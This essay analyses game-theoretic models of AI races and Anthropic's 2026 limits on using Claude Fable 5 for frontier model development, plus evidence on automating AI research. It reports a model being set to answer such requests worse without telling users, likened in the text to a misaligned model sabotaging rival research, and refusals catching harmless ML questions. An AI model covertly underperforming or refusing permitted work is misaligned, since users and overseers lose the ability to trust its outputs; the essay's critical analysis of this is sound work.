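The team with the highest $c-s$ finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$. Each team chooses the precautions that serve it best, given what the others choose.

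If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster comes out as

$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

whenever $\mu$ is less than $en$, and as zero otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $e=1$ and $\mu=2$, the three formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
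|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row of the table. More knowledge of where the teams stand also tends to raise the danger, because it gives a team that knows it is weak a reason to take risks and a leader that knows a rival is close behind a reason to cut precautions.

Adding teams can make the race safer, however, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With $e=0.5$ and $\mu=5$, the probability of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

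In the formula for ignorant teams, enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, $en$, so reducing enmity can have the same effect as reducing the number of teams. With $\mu=2$ and enmity at 1, cutting the teams from five to two removes the danger, and so does keeping all five and reducing enmity to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, and merging teams. Merging lowers $n$ without excluding any researchers.

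In this model, $n$ is the number of developers, and no variable represents the number of scientists. If a developer dismisses half its staff or refuses to let a university group use its best AI system, $n$ does not change. Excluding those people lowers the risk only if some of them would otherwise have set up or strengthened a competing developer.

A small $n$ does not guarantee safety either. With $e=1$ and $\mu=1$, two ignorant teams still have a 50% chance of disaster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that competition between the United States and China alone could lead both to neglect safety until people lose control of AI altogether.

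### Two players and one decision

Vincent Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) applies game theory to the decision to start recursive self-improvement. At a workshop in October 2026, Conitzer heard people describe that decision as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if neither had. Others disagreed, so he worked out when the description fits.

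Two players each decide whether to start a run. A player who starts one gains 1. Each run also does expected damage $r$ to both players, and two runs do twice the damage. In the table, player A's payoff comes first.

| | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | $1-2r,\ 1-2r$ | $1-r,\ -r$ |
| A refrains | $-r,\ 1-r$ | $0,\ 0$ |

Starting changes A's payoff by $1-r$ whatever B does, so A starts if $r$ is below 1. The same is true of B. But if $r$ is above ½, both are worse off when both start than when neither does. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when $r$ is between ½ and 1.

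Conitzer gives an example from each range. At $r=3/4$ each player gains ¼ by starting, whatever the other does, so both start and end up with −½ instead of the 0 they would get if neither started. At $r=1/4$ both start and are better off, with ½ each. At $r=3/2$ a player who starts loses ½, apart from the harm to the other, so neither has any reason to start.

With more players, the same reasoning favours the danger argument. If all $n$ players start, each gets $1-nr$, so the trap covers every $r$ between $1/n$ and 1. At $r=0.2$, two players who both start gain 0.6 each, while ten who all start lose 1 each.

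Limiting the game to a single player removes the trap, but the harm can remain. In the table, if A starts alone at $r=3/4$, A gains ¼ and B loses ¾. B bears this loss even without the ability to start a run, and A has no selfish reason to count it. A monopoly on self-improvement is therefore safe for others only if the monopolist cares about them or answers to them.

Conitzer then drops the assumption that the damage adds up. Self-improvement may be either always disastrous or always harmless, with nobody yet knowing which, and in that case a second run adds no risk to the first. At $r=3/2$, if one player has already started, the other gets −½ by joining in and −3/2 by holding back. If one player refrains, the other gets −½ by starting and 0 by refraining. Each player therefore does best by copying the other. This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone keeps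 to the plan. Conitzer compares it to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. If the neighbour is lighting candles anyway, a tenant may as well enjoy some too, although both would be better off with none.

With damage of this kind, the game is never a Prisoner's Dilemma. If $r$ is below 1, both players start and both come out ahead. If it is above 1, both are content to refrain as long as each trusts the other to do the same. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions, and that nobody understands the risks well enough to say what $r$ is. Players will therefore work with different guesses, and the one with the lowest guess will start first, which is another instance of the unilateralist's curse.

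### When secrecy hides restraint

A participant who would gladly hold back if a rival did the same needs some way to know that the rival is holding back. Secrecy keeps methods from careless rivals, but it can also prevent participants from checking what the others are doing.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their AI. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate $\beta$.

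The result depends on the effective hazard, a number measuring how dangerous it is to race. If it is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, two firms that start level with safety can't keep to a safe pace forever, because either would gain by racing. If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, racing forever no longer makes sense for them. In between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With $g=1/2$, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Two participants are therefore enough for a race, especially when the danger looks modest. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits.

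Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a time $L$. A firm that secretly abandons the agreed pace $g$ for full speed gains a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival can react. If $L$ is a year and $g$ is ½, that lead equals six months of work at full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, mutual restraint breaks down if $L$ exceeds a certain threshold. They suggest lowering this risk by adding a participant, an outside evaluator such as METR that would work inside the firm and report on its unreleased models.

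This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their older model choose their precautions once and can't respond to what they later learn about a rival. They can use knowledge only to judge whether a gamble is likely to succeed. When firms can watch each other and respond, each can use what it knows to make its restraint depend on the other's. The newer model is closer to the situation of real developers, who release a series of AI systems over several years. Armstrong and colleagues also noted in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

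A firm can also show how capable its models are without publishing its training methods, for instance by letting an evaluator confirm that it has kept to an agreed pace. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rivals may look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

### People, models and computing power

Anyone who justifies excluding people both because they are dangerous and because their contribution would be negligible has to explain how both can be true of the same person.

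One answer is that the danger comes from access to top models and enough computing power. If AI can do the research, a group with both has the equivalent of a large laboratory, however little its members know. Automation would then increase the number of possible developers while making individual researchers less useful.

As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did the whole job after a single prompt that gave no real detail on how to proceed. The resulting model was poor, which didn't surprise him, given how little computing power it had. He noted that the importance of scale may reassure anyone who doesn't want ordinary users to train very capable models, but that AI companies have far more resources and better internal models.

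OpenAI's founders also came to put more weight on computing power. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that massive computing clusters mattered less, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*. OpenAI says that by early 2017 the founders had realised they would need "vast quantities of compute", costing billions of dollars a year.

This answer makes the two arguments consistent, but it also changes what they justify. If most groups are held back by a lack of computing power, the precaution that matters is controlling large clusters and the use of top models to train new ones. Most scientists couldn't start a dangerous run even if they knew every method, so keeping the methods from them would prevent very little.

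Secrecy would protect more if an idea were all that self-improving AI still required. Bostrom considered a world in which hardware is plentiful and one last algorithmic insight sets off an intelligence explosion. He thought openness would then make it more likely that a small group gained control of the future. But if a person might supply that insight, human researchers still matter a great deal, and the argument that they are irrelevant is wrong.

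A defender of exclusion can reply that AI will supply the insights, and that people are dangerous because they might take a secret method to a rival with the hardware to use it. This is a coherent argument for keeping particular methods confidential and for restricting some uses of the best models, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. It doesn't justify excluding a legislator who votes on whether training may go ahead, because voting doesn't give anyone the means to start a training run.

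Outside reviewers are a harder case. Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it didn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. A reviewer can often test a finished model without learning how the developer trained it. But to judge whether the training method is safe, a reviewer must learn the method, and could then describe it to a rival.

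## A test case: the limits on using Claude Fable 5 for AI development

In June 2026 Anthropic acted on a version of the danger argument by trying to stop customers from using its best public model to build rival frontier models. Within two days it had to change how it did this.

### The safeguards of June 9

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to the general public with extra classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check each request for certain subjects. If a classifier detected hacking, risky biology or an attempt at distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

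Anthropic treated requests for help with frontier model development differently. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, it announced that Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less well, and that users would not be able to tell. The passage, reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), gave three examples of such work: pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and the design of machine learning chips.

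Anthropic said it could alter a prompt before it reached the model, use steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or fine-tune only a small number of the model's weights. It also promised in the card that Claude "will still respond helpfully to user requests" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If 0.1% of organisations received all of the interventions and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguards would weaken the responses to about 30% of their requests. The share would be smaller if these organisations sent more requests than average.

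### Why Anthropic wanted to slow other developers

The card traced the policy to a few paragraphs in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published four months earlier, in February. There the company considered the harm it might do even if its own models stayed safe. By building powerful models, it could be "accelerating other AI developers", who might then build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards.

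Anthropic listed three ways this could happen. First, other developers might distil its models. Second, they might obtain its trade secrets through leaks or work out how to improve their own models by studying Claude. Third, its commercial success might speed up the whole field by attracting investment and encouraging chip makers to expand supply.

In June, Anthropic gave a new reason for its safeguards, "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", which is not quite the same as any of these. A model that speeds up work on its own successor can also speed up work on someone else's model. A customer who asks Claude to fix a distributed training system, for example, is using it as an engineer, not distilling the model or stealing a secret.

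Anthropic was also unsure in February whether acceleration is bad on balance. In a footnote, it explained that faster progress leaves less time to study AI systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. Faster progress also leaves developers less time to improve safety practices and the rest of the world less time to adapt or regulate. But it might preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It might also bring very advanced AI while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And very advanced AI might then arrive before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress speeds up even more.

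A company can be uncertain about all this and still want to slow down its less careful rivals without contradicting itself. Most of the benefits on Anthropic's list come from careful or democratic developers moving quickly. But this reasoning supports the policy only if the developers it slows are the less careful or undemocratic ones.

After the release, Anthropic gave a second reason for the safeguards. A spokesperson told Fortune that they also protected the US and allied lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, for instance by preventing Claude from optimising an adversary's chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said that foreign adversaries were the main target, but he considers terms of service and account bans almost useless against them.

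### Concealment, lost access and commercial motive

Critics responded angrily within hours. It helps to consider their complaints about concealment, access and motive separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Most of the anger was about the limits being concealed. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and most recently led such work at the research institute AI2, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". Dean Ball, a policy writer who expects AI companies to become largely automated, called the unannounced degrading of machine-learning research "shockingly hostile and a terrible look" in a post quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

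Anthropic had disclosed the policy but hid each application of it, which made the model harder for outside scientists to study. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that academics would be unable to benchmark the model. If a university group had tested how well Fable 5 could speed up a training run and got a poor result, it could not have told whether the model was bad at the task or the safeguards had weakened it. Outsiders rely on such tests to judge how close AI is to building its own successor.

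The hidden safeguards also awkwardly resembled a danger described in the card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists undermining research inside other large AI developers among the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The safeguards had Fable 5 do a mild version of this on Anthropic's instructions, though the motive and scale were very different. But a customer who received subtly worse training code could not have known whether Anthropic or the model was responsible.

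The complaint about lost access would have applied even if Anthropic had been open about the limits from the start. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, posted imaginary replies in which the model declines to help with AI for cancer or becomes "a bit dumb" about AI for Alzheimer's disease. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity". His examples go well beyond the rule on frontier development, which was about building large language models. They fit the biology classifiers better, since Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

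Lambert made a narrower and stronger case about access in a second post, *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, arguing that science depends on independent people evaluating one another's ideas and can't advance "only within a monolith". On this view, excluding researchers means losing the work they would have done, and the developer also loses people who could have told it that it was wrong.

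The third complaint was that safety was a cover for business interests. Lambert described the hidden rule as one of several "market entrenchment tactics". Ball thought the episode gave much more credibility to people who say that AI safety is hype in the service of monopoly. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected mainly to Anthropic's continued use of its best model for its own frontier research.

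### The right to refuse a rival

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the fullest defence of the limits. He thinks Anthropic has "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable 5, even though its motives may be partly competitive and partly about safety. He also argued that Anthropic was never going to release the model without safeguards, so critics should have compared Fable 5 with the public's alternative, which was using Opus 4.8 all the time.

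That is a good answer to anyone who thinks customers have a right to Anthropic's best model for every purpose. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to create competing models, and few people would expect a company in another industry to help its competitors. But this is a defence of ordinary commercial freedom that would apply equally to a company selling accounting software. It is not evidence that the restriction makes self-improving AI any safer.

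Mowshowitz sided with the critics on concealment, though he could see how Anthropic had arrived at it. Attackers can see when they have triggered a visible safeguard, so they can keep rewording a request until it gets through. To withstand this, a visible classifier has to block a much wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. A hidden classifier can be narrow because attackers can't see when they have triggered it.

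Mowshowitz thought this reasoning left out the effect on everyone else. Even if only 0.03% of requests triggered the hidden safeguards, the users behind 3% of requests might worry that theirs had, and suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. He considered that far worse than openly downgrading 0.3% of requests, because users would then know when they had been downgraded and would still get Opus 4.8. The 0.03% is Anthropic's estimate and the other percentages are illustrations, but the point about suspicion seems right. Many of the replies Mowshowitz saw on Twitter confidently claimed that the real rate must have been much higher than Anthropic's estimate.

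### What Anthropic changed and what it kept

Late on June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic backed down and promised that users would see every intervention. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement, in which Anthropic explained that hidden safeguards had let it launch quickly "with very few false positives", called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

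Anthropic then revised the system card on June 11. The two versions differ in more than the notice to users.

| | June 9 version | June 11 version |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a flagged request | Fable 5 answers less effectively | Opus 4.8 answers in the apps; by default, the programming interface blocks the request |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or why the request failed |
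| Stated grounds | Less careful developers, and the ability of recent models to speed up their own development | Less careful developers |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No figure, but no effect on "the vast majority" of AI development or research |

Anthropic kept the restriction itself and still flagged the same three examples of frontier development. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

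The clause about models accelerating their own development was the passage's most direct reference to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic noted in the card's changelog that it had updated the description of the safeguards, but did not explain why it removed this clause. There is little reason to read much into the deletion, because Anthropic kept the concern about other developers, which makes little sense unless Claude can speed up their work.

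The missing estimate of 0.03% matters more. Anthropic acknowledged in the new version that it had put the classifiers' "robustness and coverage" first to launch sooner, and a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives. Anthropic's remedy for concealment therefore probably made the loss of access worse. One reader of Lambert's second post reported that Fable 5 had flagged a question about why so little work had followed an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. This is only an anecdote, but a broader filter would catch harmless questions of this kind.

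Lambert accepted the change as a real improvement because he could now test Fable 5 in his own work and know when he had run into a restriction. He wrote that the silent manipulation had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. He still wanted access to the model without these safeguards, and proposed that Anthropic set up a programme to give it to academics and non-profit researchers after checking who they were.

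### The rule since June

The rule remained in place after an interruption over a different matter, a US export-control directive of June 12 described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which covers Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and refers to data from September 2026, still lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests the company blocks. Its examples now include writing low-level code for "certain non-standard chips", an addition that fits the national security reason better than a general worry about careless developers.

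Developers who use Claude through the API now receive a specific label when a request falls under the rule. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* defines the label as covering requests that could help develop competing AI models, and warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. Anthropic bills customers for these refusals even when the model produces no output. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and it limits the charge to categories in which it measures few false positives. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate, but if its measurement is sound, the classifier has become more precise since June.

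Neither document names Fable 5.2, so they don't settle whether the same rule applies to the newer model.

Academics who work on AI have no published route to an exemption. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a verification programme that gives vetted life scientists access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1 and announces that a similar one for cybersecurity will follow soon. It names no equivalent for AI development. On its help page, Anthropic invites people whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked to send feedback, but the further access it says it may offer is for biology and cyberdefence.

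It is hard to say how unusual the rule is. Anthropic told Fortune that a ban on using a model to create competing systems is standard in the industry. That comparison concerns contract terms, which companies enforce mainly by closing accounts after a violation. It doesn't show that OpenAI or Google also use classifiers to block such requests as they arrive. In June, Understanding AI, whose question "What is protein?" had triggered a downgrade, judged that Fable 5's filters as a whole were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

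### A danger argument with an awkward fit

Anthropic's stated reason is a version of the danger argument. The company did not claim that outside researchers had nothing to contribute, and its own tests suggested that human researchers still mattered. It concluded that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones, and it saw no sustained AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress. In September it still rated Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers.

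Mowshowitz noticed a tension in Anthropic's judgement that the model was too weak to count as a serious risk from automated research, yet strong enough that rivals shouldn't have its help with their own research. Both parts can be right, because a model needs much less ability to speed up a rival's engineers than to replace them. But that explanation holds only if people still do essential work at the rival company, contrary to the irrelevance argument's assumption. If Anthropic had believed that human researchers no longer mattered, it would have had to worry much more about rivals' models and computing power than about whether their staff had a good assistant.

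The danger argument supports the restriction only weakly, because Anthropic was worried about companies with weaker safeguards than its own, and the classifier evaluates requests without assessing the developers who send them. A rival with excellent safeguards, a rival with none and a university group would all get the same downgrade if they sent the same question about distributed training. In the models of AI races, a longer lead for a careful developer reduces the danger, provided the developer uses the time for safety work, but the rule doesn't commit Anthropic to doing that.

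The amount of delay is also uncertain. Someone who triggers the classifier loses Fable 5's advantage over the next best model. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, said Fable 5 is 10 to 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and other frontier models, presumably on benchmarks. A large rival can partly make up for the loss with its own unreleased models and hundreds of engineers, but a small academic group can't, even though it is much less likely to start a dangerous training run.

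In its favour, the rule is narrow and has been applied openly since June 11. It takes away one use of one tool, and it doesn't stop outside scientists from testing how Fable 5 behaves in most situations, publishing on AI or using the model for other kinds of research.

The lack of exemptions is harder to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic considers misuse of its models in biology potentially catastrophic, yet it has found a way to vet biologists. If the problem in AI research is careless frontier developers, a similar check could separate them from a university laboratory. A purely commercial rule might well look like this one, and a heading in the revised card adds to the suspicion of a commercial motive by calling the original measures "competitive use safeguards". There is also an innocent explanation, which is that a vetted academic who used Fable 5 to find a better training method would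 normally publish it, and every developer, careful or not, could then use it. But biologists can also publish dangerous findings, and that has not stopped Anthropic from vetting them.

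## How much AI research still depends on people

The irrelevance argument holds only if AI does every step of AI research, including deciding whether the other steps are worth doing. By autumn 2026, AI was doing most of the execution at Anthropic, writing code and running experiments that somebody had already specified. It was worse at judging results, and people still chose most of the research directions.

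Many of the measurements come from Anthropic, which decided what to measure and what to publish. The company discloses most of the weaknesses in its data, but some that change what the headline figures mean are in footnotes.

### Execution

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote over 80% of the company's new code in May 2026. Anthropic considers this figure cautious because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that other software generated. By September the share was over 90%, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter.

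Anthropic admits that lines of code are a poor measure of research. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate what the eightfold rise implied for a researcher's whole output. If the new lines are as good as the old ones, the gain from coding agents is more than twofold in all of his economic models. Others at METR disagree with him.

Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

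The figure of 52 depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it does not measure a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models with a person working on the same code is more informative, and the models are now far ahead. But Anthropic sets the goal in advance, and timing the code is enough to tell whether a change helped.

Claude can also work from vaguer instructions. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. The success rate is weaker evidence than this example, because another Claude model decides which sessions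 succeeded and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

Researchers outside Anthropic have also found that agents can handle the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two long research projects. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug for them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

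### Judgement

Anthropic's April 2026 project on having weaker models supervise stronger ones went beyond execution, because Claude agents designed the experiments themselves. Their score depended on a floor and a ceiling. The floor, $P_{floor}$, is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling, $P_{ceiling}$, is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A method that reaches performance $P$ scores the share of the gap it closes:

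$$\frac{P-P_{floor}}{P_{ceiling}-P_{floor}}$$

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had about ten times as much working time, but they cost much less per hour, at about $22.

People had chosen this problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents could always measure their progress. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so someone had to ask whether 97% on the test meant success on the real problem, which couldn't be determined from the rubric.

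Anthropic tested judgement more directly with records of its researchers' work. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as a model's poor benchmark score. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

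This sample favours the model because it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. When it ran the same test on 127 other moments, in which the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

How often a model would beat a researcher over a whole project depends on how often researchers go astray. Suppose that a share $q$ of their decisions are detours and all the rest are strong moves. The model then wins a share

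$$0.64q+0.20(1-q)$$

of the comparisons. If one decision in ten is a detour, that is about 24%. To win half the time, the model would need researchers who went wrong in 68% of their decisions. Real decisions don't divide so neatly, so these are only illustrations, but they show how far the 64% is from a general victory. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because it shows newer models improving on the same kind of moment.

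### Two papers and a strict reviewer

Kirgis and colleagues designed a method, which they call a shadow evaluation, to test the judgement that a fixed score doesn't measure. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, but not the paper itself. The original authors then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Because the findings aren't online, the agent can't look them up or remember them from its training.

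The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model is suited to. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional credits for experiments, and full web access.

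The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The literature reviews impressed them, and they recognised the agents' first hypotheses as similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them after disappointing results. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then, with more than 100 hours left, began arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called that "a huge leap".

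AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

To test whether the software around the model might explain the earlier results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its native coding tool. That agent improved on the earlier work by using a real-world dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and again produced no original contribution.

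Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading and might have preferred their own approach. Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose, and the study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early belief. Even with these limitations, a score of 1 out of 6 is a clear failure. The more serious limitation is that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development resembles these projects. If most of it consists of improving a known score, the agents' failures matter much less.

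Other tests of judgement give similar results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the estimate for humans was 77%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points either way, so the score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Wang (2026) reran the comparison in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so they apparently had not improved on their predecessors at this task, though they had at many others.

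Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average in October. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached about 82% by mid-November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a weakness in a system meant to decide which of its results to keep.

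An AI system that scores 82% may still save a lot of labour, but someone able to judge all of the work has to find and fix the remaining 18%.

### Choosing the question

A person supplied the question in all of these tests except one part of Epoch's. *TASTE* comes closest to testing whether models can set a research direction, but its models only had to choose between existing proposals.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an attempt to hand over this step as well. A coding agent with written instructions formed its own questions and produced five finished papers, with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody checked these ratings against human decisions. In development runs, the kind of research produced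 shifted with the one or two sentences that set the research area, so a person could still steer the project by changing them.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and Claude did this work under human supervision. The 26% is much smaller than the share of code Claude was writing by then, which was 90%. An engineer who decides what to build and has Claude write every line may well be leading the work without writing any of the code.

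### Twice the pace, with the evidence removed

A developer could automate much of its work and still gain little speed if the rest had to wait for people. METR investigated whether automation had sped up work at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, its staff examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

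METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, measured mainly by Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of general capability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

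Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which again justifies a restriction by appeal to danger. The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they also include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful part for judging how much the work still depends on people. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

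The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also differed. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

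A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the people involved, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Her reasoning starts from the fact that model capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If the growth of compute stays the same, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Let $s$ be the share of earlier progress that came from methods. To double total progress, methods must then improve faster by a factor of

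$$1+\frac{1}{s}$$

The figure is 3 if methods previously supplied half of the progress and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra widens the range to 2–3, partly because AI may not account for all of the acceleration.

New methods come from labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour when the computing power for experiments is fixed. To find better methods 2 to 3 times faster, a company would need 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Good ideas also run out sooner at that pace, and Cotra roughly guesses that labour is now sped up about 10 times. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

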